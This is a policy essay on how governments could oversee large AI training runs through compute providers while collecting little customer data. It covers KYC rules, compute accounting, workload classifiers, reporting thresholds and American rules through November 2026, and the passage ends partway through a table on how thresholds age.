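# Overseeing large AI training runs through compute providers while collecting little customer data

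## What compute oversight is for, and what it can expose

Compute oversight is a form of AI regulation in which a government learns about the training of large AI models from the companies that supply the computing power. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialized chips at once, and many developers rent those chips. Providers bill for the chips, so they know who each customer is and roughly how much computing the customer did. Several governments want some of this information. But the records also cover many customers who are irrelevant to an AI regulator, and even the relevant customers have secrets that the regulator does not need.

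Compute oversight involves four parties. The regulator is a government body, usually the Commerce Department in American proposals. The compute provider runs AI data centers and either rents out the capacity or uses it itself; Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google are the best-known examples. The AI developer is the firm training a very large model. The ordinary customer might be a hospital storing files, a shop hosting its website or a graduate student renting eight chips for a weekend.

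*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for cloud companies, defines a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. During a run, software feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its answers are and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the answers less wrong. These steps are all arithmetic, and AI chips are processors that do enormous amounts of it in parallel. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

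Providers can work out this number without looking at the model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that they bill by the chip-hour and that chip-hours convert to operations. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations, the figure in the American rules described below, takes about 28 million chip-hours. That would take 20,000 such chips about two months, and the student with eight of them nearly 400 years. Size alone therefore separates the largest developers from almost everyone else, which is the main reason to think that oversight could leave ordinary customers alone.

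### Why governments look to compute providers

These proposals are modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) regulation in banking. Many countries require banks to check who their clients are and report suspicious transactions, to catch money laundering and terrorist financing. A KYC rule for compute would require providers to verify who a customer is, and who ultimately owns it, before or while selling that customer large amounts of computing.

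The usual reasons for overseeing AI training through compute providers are that compute is measurable and that a small number of firms control most of it (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). Egan and Heim estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, which has made it impractical for most developers to build their own data centers. In April 2024, three American companies held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). That figure covers all rented servers, so it is only a rough guide to who holds the AI chips. Rented chips are also easier to control than exported ones, because a provider can cut off a customer's account the same day, while a seller cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

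The alternative is to rely on what developers report about themselves. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think these reports may be unreliable because developers have growing reasons to obscure their results. They want compute providers to act as intermediaries, as airlines and banks already do when they check customers' identities. They find that providers could probably use data they mostly have already to determine what kind of job is running (such as training a model or serving one to users) and how much compute it has used. Checking finer details, such as what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, currently requires access to the customer's code and data.

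Some leading developers run their own data centers or have very close ties to the company that runs them, which weakens this kind of oversight. Both papers would extend the duties to in-house computing. That would close the legal gap, but when the provider and developer are one firm, the provider's report is another self-report, and the regulator loses its independent source of information.

### What a regulator may want to know

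Different benefits of compute oversight require different data, so anyone designing a scheme needs to consider them separately. People who favor oversight tend to list them together.

One purpose of compute oversight is early warning. Egan and Heim hope that a KYC scheme would alert the government to sudden advances in capability while there is still time to respond. The regulator therefore needs to learn promptly that someone is planning or carrying out an unusually large run, how large it is, and whom to contact. It needs no information about customers with smaller runs, and it could even do without the customer's name until the run was large enough to justify a call.

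Another purpose of oversight is to check what developers have reported. If the law already requires a developer to declare its large runs, the regulator has the developer's name and reported compute, and needs only the provider's figure for comparison. This exposes little additional customer data. Catching developers who failed to declare requires more information, because the regulator needs some way to learn that an undeclared customer has exceeded the reporting threshold.

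Enforcing export controls depends on knowing who the customer is. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years those restrictions did not cover renting the same chips through the cloud. To enforce a limit on renting, an official must know the customer's legal identity, its ultimate owner, where that owner is headquartered, and roughly how many chips the customer rents. What the customer is training hardly matters. Egan and Heim see no strategic concern in a Chinese firm's use of a handful of chips, so even here a regulator could leave out small accounts.

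Of the purposes of compute oversight, tracing people after an incident conflicts most with collecting little customer data. Investigators start with an attack or the discovery of a dangerous model and work back to a person. To do that, they need old records of who held the account, who paid, and when and from which internet addresses someone logged in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's case for its 2024 proposal rests heavily on the need to trace foreign hackers, who rent American servers, abandon them quickly and often go through resellers that may not track identity at all. Hardly any of the stored records will ever matter to an investigation, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

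Heim and colleagues mention uses that don't require customers' names, such as tracking national trends in computing or its environmental impact. A single form for every purpose would have to collect all the data that the most demanding purpose requires. The 2024 US proposal came close to this. Allison and Triolo read it as an attempt to address three problems at once: hacking from rented servers, Chinese firms getting around the chip controls, and the safety of new AI models.

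### The American rules, 2021 to 2026

The American effort began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Industry resisted, and the work stalled.

Section 4.2 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) called for three kinds of reports. Developers of powerful general-purpose models would report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their safety-test results. Anyone with a large computing cluster would report its location and total capacity. Cloud providers would report foreign customers who used their machines for a large training run. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster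 counted as large if it sat in one data center with fast internal links and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

The bureau's proposed rule followed in January 2024, and it had two layers. Under the first, every American provider of rented computing would keep a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer it would obtain:

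- the customer's name, including every name under which a business operates;
- an address, and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, down to card, account or virtual-currency wallet numbers;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each use;
- the names of beneficial owners, meaning individuals with substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake.

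Providers would hold these records themselves and send the department an annual description of the program. The second layer covered large training runs by foreign customers. Within 15 days, the provider would send the department a named report that repeated all the identity fields. The report would also give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, the model of AI chip, how the weights would be protected, and any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code.

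The proposal did minimize data collection in one small way. After public comments, the bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because checking them would be burdensome and was not necessary to establish who someone was.

*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the proposed rule's identity checks but advised against monitoring AI training until allied countries had agreed to matching rules. The AI policy archive AGORA, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump had already removed the basis for the AI monitoring on January 20, 2025, by revoking the 2023 order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) left in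 place the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers and the national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

The US government has since taken two separate steps. In June 2026, the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Under the order, this framework cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license for advanced chips that they know will go into data centers providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

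### What the records can expose

The training report in the 2024 proposal would have been useful to a competitor. Multiplying the number of operations by the price of computing gives a fair idea of the developer's budget. The completion date suggests when the next model will arrive. If the model later performs better than expected for its compute, a rival learns that the developer has found a more efficient method. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and might entrench American dominance.

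Personal data is at risk mostly in the identification layer. A freelancer's or student's business address may be their home address, and their payment details may be those of a personal credit card. For a company, a log of administrators' internet addresses and login times shows where and when its staff work. This layer had no size threshold. The proposal's definition of rented computing included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, so a foreign customer who never used an AI chip would have had to provide the same information as one training a very large model. Americans would also have been affected, because a provider has to ask every customer something to find out who is foreign. Under the bureau's explanatory text, providers would have collected the basic fields from all prospective customers and verified only the foreign ones. The bureau asked for comments on whether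 providers should have to delete the data they had collected on accounts that proved to be purely American.

Records collected for one purpose may be used for others. The 2024 proposal would have let the bureau follow up any training report with requests for further information on activities or risks of national security concern, which is a very loose limit. Lu worries that assessing a model could require a more intrusive step, opening the customer's data. The draft rule depended partly on a model's capabilities but didn't specify who would judge them or how, and two runs of equal size can look the same from outside even if one model is dangerous and the other harmless. All three big American providers offer encryption and sealed computing environments designed to keep even their own staff out. Lu argues that a government order to bypass these protections may be an unconstitutional search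 under the Fourth Amendment, and that making a provider write the decryption tools is probably compelled speech under the First.

This argument gives much less protection to usage figures and payment details. American courts have often held that people lose their Fourth Amendment claim over information they hand to a business. Lu expects that doctrine to limit the privacy of usage metrics, and expects routine reporting of them to survive a First Amendment challenge. If Lu is right, the Constitution will protect the contents of a training run far better than the fact, timing and size of the run. Customers would have to rely mainly on the design of the oversight scheme to protect those details.

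A register of training runs could also be stolen. In 2020, the SolarWinds breach was revealed, in which hackers linked to Russia had entered the networks of the United States and allied governments. The first cloud-identity order came afterwards, in January 2021. No register of training runs existed for the hackers to steal, so the case is evidence only of how well governments guard their networks. But a file listing the world's largest training runs, with their dates, weight-protection arrangements and recent security failures, would help anyone hoping to steal a model choose a target.

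### Data minimization and four questions

Data minimization is the rule that a system collects, shares and keeps only the data its stated purpose requires. The purpose has to come first. A login history is excessive for early warning and close to indispensable for tracing an attacker, so nobody can call a field necessary or unnecessary until the regulator has said what it is for. Four questions put the rule to work on any particular design:

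1. What is learned, including anything a reader could infer by combining the fields?
2. Who learns it, counting providers, resellers and other agencies as well as the regulator?
3. For how long do they hold it?
4. What does the scheme miss?

The last question is needed because a scheme that collected nothing would do perfectly on the other three. The 2024 proposal does badly on the first two if its purpose is early warning. The department would have learned a foreign customer's card number along with the size of its run, and resellers and providers would have held copies. On the third, it set a minimum period for providers to keep identity records but no maximum. Despite all this collection, the reports covered only foreign customers. An American developer renting the same chips from the same provider for an equally large run would not have appeared in them, and the government would have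 had to rely on that developer's own account.

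## Choosing the least intrusive data that answers the question

Compute providers keep several kinds of records on each customer, and some reveal far more than others. A bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. A minute of sensor readings from those chips can be enough to identify the type of neural network the customer is training. A scheme that aims to collect little data would start with the bill and take more detailed readings only when the regulator can't answer its question from the bill.

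### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers, read their privacy policies, and sorted what providers can know into five layers. In the table below, a node is a single computer in a data center, usually with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on one job.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already hold it? | What it reveals | How easily a customer can falsify it |
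|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Who the customer is, and where and when its staff work | Fairly easily |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines work together, and in what rhythm | With effort, and probably a slower job |
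| Node-level data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Whether the job is training, and sometimes the type of model | With effort, and probably a slower job |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Almost everything about the model | Easily, unless the chip vouches for what it ran |

A regulator that wants to know the size of a training run gives up little accuracy by starting with billing data. Names, addresses and card numbers are the most personal data and among the least reliable, because a determined customer can fake many of them, and they add nothing to an estimate of size. Billing data reveals much less about anyone, and a customer can hardly falsify it, because the provider counts the chips and hours itself and loses money if the count is too low. This safeguard fails when the provider and the developer are the same firm.

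Heim and colleagues warn that some cluster and node readings, though technical and seemingly harmless, could expose details of a customer's data. They want providers to state in their terms of service how they collect, store and use this metadata. They consider it unacceptable for providers to inspect code and data directly. Confidential computing, in which protected hardware produces a verifiable record of what it ran, may eventually let customers prove facts about their code and data without disclosing either.

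### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer or workload used. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the average share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The bill shows the number of chips, their type (and so their peak speed) and the time, but not utilization. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical estimate, which combines billing data with an assumed utilization, from an empirical one, which uses hardware measurements.

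Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, but only about 6 × 10^25 at 40 percent utilization. If the reporting threshold is 10^26, as it was in the revoked American order, the customer would be over it at peak speed and well under it at 40 percent utilization.

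A provider with only billing data would have to flag this customer, and would need more intrusive data to clear it. The customer can have passed 10^26 operations only if its average utilization over the 90 days was above 65 percent, so that average is all the provider needs to check. It could do so from its own readings and keep or report only the answer, without sharing a second-by-second log.

Cluster-level data would sometimes be enough. A node draws considerably more power when it is working than when it is idle, so a power log might show that the chips were idle more than 35 percent of the time, in which case they could not have performed 10^26 operations. Power is less useful for estimating how much work a busy chip is doing. Heim and colleagues note that it does not rise in proportion to performance, although calibrating for a particular device may help.

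The rule could instead assume a fixed utilization. Heim and colleagues use 34 percent in their illustration of a very large run. Assuming 50 percent for everyone would clear the customer above without any measurement, but could miss an unusually efficient run. Assuming peak speed would avoid that risk, but it would flag customers whose true utilization was 40 percent when they had done only two-fifths of the reportable amount of computation. In practice, this choice determines how often anyone looks at node-level data.

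The rule also has to define its terms precisely. The standard utilization counter on Nvidia chips records the share of time in which the chip was running anything, so it can read close to 100 percent during a run that achieves 40 percent of peak speed. A regulator that used that counter would wrongly conclude that the example customer had crossed the threshold. The number format also matters, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. At 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, the same rental yields about 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the same price. Published calculations can also get this wrong. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but at the 16-bit peak speed those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 would be enough.

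The total number of operations covers everything a customer did, so it only sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run. A customer that used 2 × 10^26 operations may have trained one reportable model or five small ones. The provider can lower that limit with cluster-level data, such as how it wired the cluster, because two groups of nodes with no network path between them are unlikely to have worked on the same run. To learn more, the provider has to ask the customer what the chips were doing or infer it.

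### Workload classification

Workload classification means inferring from usage patterns whether chips are training a model, running one (inference) or doing something else. This is possible because these jobs use the hardware differently. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, move data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. A model that serves the public sends out answers all day, and its load varies with demand.

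The most often quoted accuracy figure, about 95 percent, measures how well classifiers identify the type of neural network a job is running. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released labeled records of 3,430 jobs from a research cluster. Using 60 seconds of readings from seven chip sensors, covering activity, memory, temperature and power, their best baseline classifier identified which of 26 network types was running 93 percent of the time. Later classifiers trained on the same data reached 95 percent. All the labeled jobs were training jobs, so neither figure measures how well a classifier can tell training from inference.

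The MIT results are better evidence of how much node-level data reveals. The best classifier used only 28 numbers, which Tang and colleagues had computed from each minute of readings to describe how the seven sensors varied together. A provider therefore can't assume that summarizing sensor data makes it harmless. The networks were well-known designs, and the classifier was trained on labeled examples of each, so a developer's unpublished design would be harder to recognize. Still, a rival could learn something from such records, and a single utilization figure averaged over 20,000 chips and three months would be far safer to share.

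More recently, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a regulator could use such data to tell if a job is training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, they ran about 1,400 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and read nine built-in counters once a second. Using 30-second windows, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on undisguised jobs on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent. Reading the counters did not measurably slow the jobs.

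These are strong results, although the largest machines in the experiments had eight chips and the runs that interest a regulator use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the counters give no access to code, weights or training data. That description seems too generous, because five of their nine counters measure the same things as sensors that Tang and colleagues used in the MIT work to identify the type of network, though the MIT sensors took readings about nine times as often.

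The method also depends on readings that haven't been tampered with. A cloud customer doesn't control the provider's monitoring software, so the provider can usually trust the readings. A firm that trains on its own chips could forge them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid this problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that weren't in its training data. The best clue was a distinctive dip in power draw when the training software updates the model's weights, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting on memory.

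An outside probe needs physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. It may also collect too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which other researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from chips' physical signals. Their own detector worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so a regulator could specify a probe that samples much less often than theirs. It is unclear how much less information such a probe would leak.

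A single power meter on the whole building is the coarsest technical source. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less, so the building's power draw rises and falls roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. They tested the detector on simulated data, and they built the simulated inference load themselves without checking it against real measurements.

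The meter records nothing about individual customers, which protects their privacy but limits what a regulator can do with its readings. It can't show how large the run is or, in a building with many tenants, whose job produced the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues also stress that they detect a repeating schedule, which is not always training. Large batches of inference, servers dedicated to reading users' prompts, and the chips' own power controllers can all produce a similar rhythm. A building meter is therefore useful for checking an operator's claim to do no training at all, but much less useful for enforcing a threshold on size.

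All these methods depend on training and inference continuing to look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they may converge. Reinforcement learning already makes them harder to tell apart, because much of its compute goes into generating answers that the model then learns from. Compute accounting would still work if they converged, because it measures only how much compute is used. But a provider would then be less able to clear a customer who uses a lot of compute just to serve a popular model.

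### False alarms and the order of checks

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if reportable runs are rare. Suppose that providers run 10,000 workloads and ten of them are reportable. A classifier with a 5 percent error rate would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 500 of the others, so only about one flag in fifty would be right. Heim and colleagues think a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Investigating a flag also means looking more closely at a customer's affairs, so each false alarm wastes time and reduces the customer's privacy.

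Filtering by hardware first reduces false alarms. Billing records alone can rule out most customers, including anyone with only eight chips. If only 200 of the 10,000 workloads have enough chips, connected by a fast enough network, the same classifier raises about ten false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 10,000 workloads | False alarms among the 200 with enough hardware |
|---|---|---|
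| 5% | about 500 | about 10 |
| 3.06%, as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests | about 306 | about 6 |
| 1% | about 100 | about 2 |

Cutting the classifier's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent reduces false alarms by a factor of five. Filtering by hardware reduces them by a factor of fifty, requires no new data, and removes the need to classify the other 9,800 workloads. A developer can evade the filter by spreading a run over many small accounts or several providers, which is known as structuring.

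Filtering by hardware is also necessary because the 2026 classifiers detect training, and most training is of no interest to the regulator. Even a perfect classifier, run on all 10,000 workloads, would flag every small fine-tuning job, including students' projects. The size of a training run has to be measured through compute accounting, and the classifier is useful mainly for determining what a large customer did with a large amount of compute.

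The arithmetic above treats each workload as a single test, but published error rates usually apply to short windows. A customer who serves a model for 90 days generates about 259,000 windows of 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag nearly 8,000 of them. If a single flag were enough to trigger a report, practically every long-running customer would be reported. Kimpson and colleagues address this by combining the windows into one running test that accumulates evidence. Their 1 percent false-alarm rate per window would otherwise produce about three false alarms a day at every building. With the running test, only 3 of 2,000 simulated buildings without a large training run set off an alarm in a day. The test's guarantee assumes that errors are independent, but a real building with one unusual, innocent workload might trip the detector repeatedly.

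Providers can also make a classifier more cautious about flagging training, which means fewer false alarms but more missed training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden runs to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers. How cautious to make the classifier shouldn't be left to whoever configures the software, because it determines how many innocent customers come under scrutiny.

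Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that combines most of these methods. The provider lists the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a frontier model. It verifies the identity of customers who want one and asks them to declare what they will use it for. It then checks the declaration with a classifier and follows up where the result is uncertain. A declaration reveals some private information, but the customer chooses the wording, and a truthful declaration can spare the customer closer inspection. It would make sense to run the utilization check before the classifier, since a customer who cannot have reached the threshold does not need to explain its workload.

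### Usage metrics and content in American law

Lu argues that the US Constitution probably protects usage figures much less than the contents of a run, which gives designers another reason to prefer billing data. Lu also doubts that a government can make providers judge a model's capabilities.

The main test for reporting duties comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case that lets the government compel a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not unduly burdensome. The time and size of a training run probably fit that description. But to report that a model could help hackers, the provider would have to decide what counts as malicious and what the model can do, often without being able to see inside an encrypted workload. Courts might not regard that report as purely factual, and would then examine the duty more strictly. A careful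 regulator would ask providers for numbers and get assessments of capability elsewhere.

On searches, Lu relies on the Supreme Court's distinction between the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, and the conversation itself. Records of compute purchased and used resemble the dialed numbers, while encrypted training data resembles the conversation. Some courts have treated encryption like a lock on a container. The argument about encrypted data is less secure, because courts have not settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in data stored in the cloud, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create one.

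Node-level readings fall somewhere between the two. Courts have declined to protect internet addresses partly because an address conveys nothing of substance, which is hard to say of readings that reveal what kind of network a customer is training. Protection may also depend heavily on why a provider examines the data, because the Fourth Amendment binds a company acting as the government's agent but not one acting for its own reasons. Lu thinks the 2024 American proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it asked them to report runs they knew about but did not require them to search for others. Many providers already collect sensor readings to improve their services, which supports the claim that they are acting for their own reasons. That claim would be harder to argue if the law required them to run a training detector on every customer, so filtering by hardware first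 may also reduce the legal risk.

Lu concedes that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the scheme may be, and that policymakers must trade off what is easy to measure against what best tracks the risk. How much usefulness is lost depends heavily on the regulator's purpose. The bill and one utilization figure give a regulator most of what it needs for early warning of a very large run, or for checking the compute a developer has declared, but very little information about whether the model is dangerous.

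## Setting the threshold that triggers a report

Once providers can estimate how much compute a customer has used, a regulator can decide how much should trigger a report. It could instead rely on standing records, where providers identify every customer when the account opens and keep the details in case an official needs them. The 2024 American proposal combined the two. It would have required standing records on all foreign customers and reports on the few with large training runs.

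A scheme based only on a threshold stores much less. The provider keeps its usual billing totals and verifies a customer's identity only when the total gets close to the threshold. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have worked roughly this way, requiring companies that operate large computing clusters to identify a customer once it used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered.

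The identity check should come well before the report, because tracing a company's ultimate owner takes time and a customer that has finished its run has little reason to cooperate. A provider could verify identity at a tenth of the reporting threshold. A customer running 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would pass 10^25 operations after about 15 days and 10^26 after about 146, which leaves the provider more than four months to complete the check.

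If providers store less data, some facts can't be recovered later. Suppose a model that took 10^24 operations to train turns out to be dangerous a year after its release. The provider may still have the invoice, but it never verified the name on it and may have deleted the login records. It probably can't establish whether two small accounts had the same owner, which makes structuring possible. Lowering the threshold afterwards doesn't bring back the missing records. A regulator that wants to trace people after an incident will therefore probably want standing records of some kind.

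### The precedent in banking

American banks have worked with a reporting threshold for decades. A bank files a currency transaction report when someone deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in one day, counting together all transactions it knows are by or for the same person. It checks identification before completing the transaction and sends the report within 15 days, the same deadline as in the 2024 compute proposal. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, counted about 20.8 million in fiscal year 2023.

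The age of the threshold explains much of that volume. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972 and had not raised it by 2023, when the equivalent sum was about $73,000. A rule meant for unusually large cash transactions had come to cover people depositing the cash from selling a used car. No AI regulator would receive that many reports, but a fixed compute threshold can also come to cover training runs that are no longer unusually large.

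Banking is also a limited precedent for data minimization, because banks have to identify every account holder whatever the size of their transactions. The $10,000 threshold limits what banks report to the government much more than what they collect. It can trigger an identity check when the person has no account, such as someone who walks in to exchange cash. To spare ordinary customers from identity checks, a compute scheme would have to treat all customers more like that walk-in, identifying them only when they cross the threshold.

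### Thresholds on operations and thresholds on capacity

Most legal thresholds for AI count the total operations used to train a model. Others measure capacity, meaning how fast a group of chips could compute at full speed. The table shows the main thresholds and their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 operations a second for a cluster | Developers, cluster owners, cloud providers | Revoked January 2025 |
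| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Exporters of model weights | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Developers | In force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | Developers | In force |
| US interim final rule, November 2026 | 12,000,000 total processing performance | Chip exporters, data center operators | In force |

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both rely on developers to report on themselves. The EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International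 Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report lists which companies to cover among the choices California makes at the start of implementation. A compute provider's own figure would let the state check a developer's claim to be under 10^26.

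A threshold on operations requires the provider to estimate utilization, and the provider often can't be sure that a customer has crossed it until the run is well under way. A capacity threshold requires only the number and type of chips, which appear in the contract before any work begins, so it avoids the node-level readings that an operations threshold sometimes needs. But it measures only how much computing a customer could do, so a firm that rents a large cluster and leaves it idle is treated the same as one that trains on it continuously.

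### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets the most important capacity threshold now in force. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately on November 19, while the bureau collects comments until January 19, 2027. It applies to the chips, not the cloud service. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that earlier chip controls did not cover renting because the bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing over a network is not an export.

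The license requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers of chips. It applies to data center customers that are based in Macau or an embargoed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The bureau decides on applications case by case. If a data center starts supplying such a customer above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator has to apply for a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to apply, until mid-February 2027. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring its customers, because one of them may rent more chips or acquire a new parent company.

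The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100's 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations a second gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. An advantage of TPP over a raw count of operations is that a customer gains nothing by switching number formats. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

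At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is about 130 times lower than the one for clusters in the 2023 order, which would have taken about 100,000 H100s to reach. It would be far too sensitive as an early warning of record-breaking training runs. It makes more sense for export control, because the bureau wants to stop listed companies from both training and running advanced models, and a few hundred chips can serve a capable model to many users.

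The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by placing 700 chips in each of ten buildings. But large cloud companies connect most of their buildings in similar ways, so the provision may cover an operator's entire network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve listed customers from the rest, and expects public comments on the aggregation method.

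The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show someone, on the ground that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This is reasonable as policy, but it reduces customers' privacy. To apply the exemption, a provider has to know what the customer's chips are doing, and it can't tell that from the number of chips. Companies train recommender systems too, so a classifier that only separates training from inference couldn't identify exempt work. The provider would have to rely on the customer's description or look more closely at its work.

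### Checking customers who turn out not to be covered

A test based on ownership intrudes more on customers' privacy, and most of the customers affected are companies that the rule was never meant to reach. A provider can't tell that a customer has no Chinese parent without finding out who its parent is. Suppose a provider has 5,000 customers, 50 of them rent more than 760 H100s, and two of those 50 belong to Chinese groups. To find those two, the provider has to establish the headquarters and ultimate parent of all 50, including the 48 that the rule doesn't apply to.

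The other 4,950 customers avoid ownership checks only if the threshold applies to each customer separately. The bureau's explanation is unclear on this point, referring in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to compute for "an entity". If a data center had to count its total supply to listed customers, eight Chinese firms with 100 H100s each would put it over the limit, and it would have to check the ownership of small customers too. Anyone who copies this design should specify that the count is per customer, or accept that the design requires something close to standing records.

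The due diligence also covers more than the license test requires. A license depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A French company with a minority investor in Shanghai would pass the headquarters test, but the provider would still learn about the investor. Some of this collection is hard to avoid because control can run through several layers of shareholders. For customers who pass, a provider could at least record only the result, the date and the evidence it relied on, instead of a full chart of their owners.

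Even so, the November rule leaves most of this information with the provider. The government sees a customer's details when someone applies for a license, and a customer who passes the check need not appear in any federal file. Another 2026 rule requires exporters to report some users directly to the government. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security began allowing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, one condition is that exporters give the bureau lists of any intended remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is. Such a list would include a student in Belarus as well as a large laboratory in Beijing.

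### How thresholds age

Privacy is a strong argument for setting high thresholds on operations. The table shows what a customer would need to reach various thresholds with H100s at 40 percent utilization.

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | 8 years | 1,000 years |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 10 months | 100 years |
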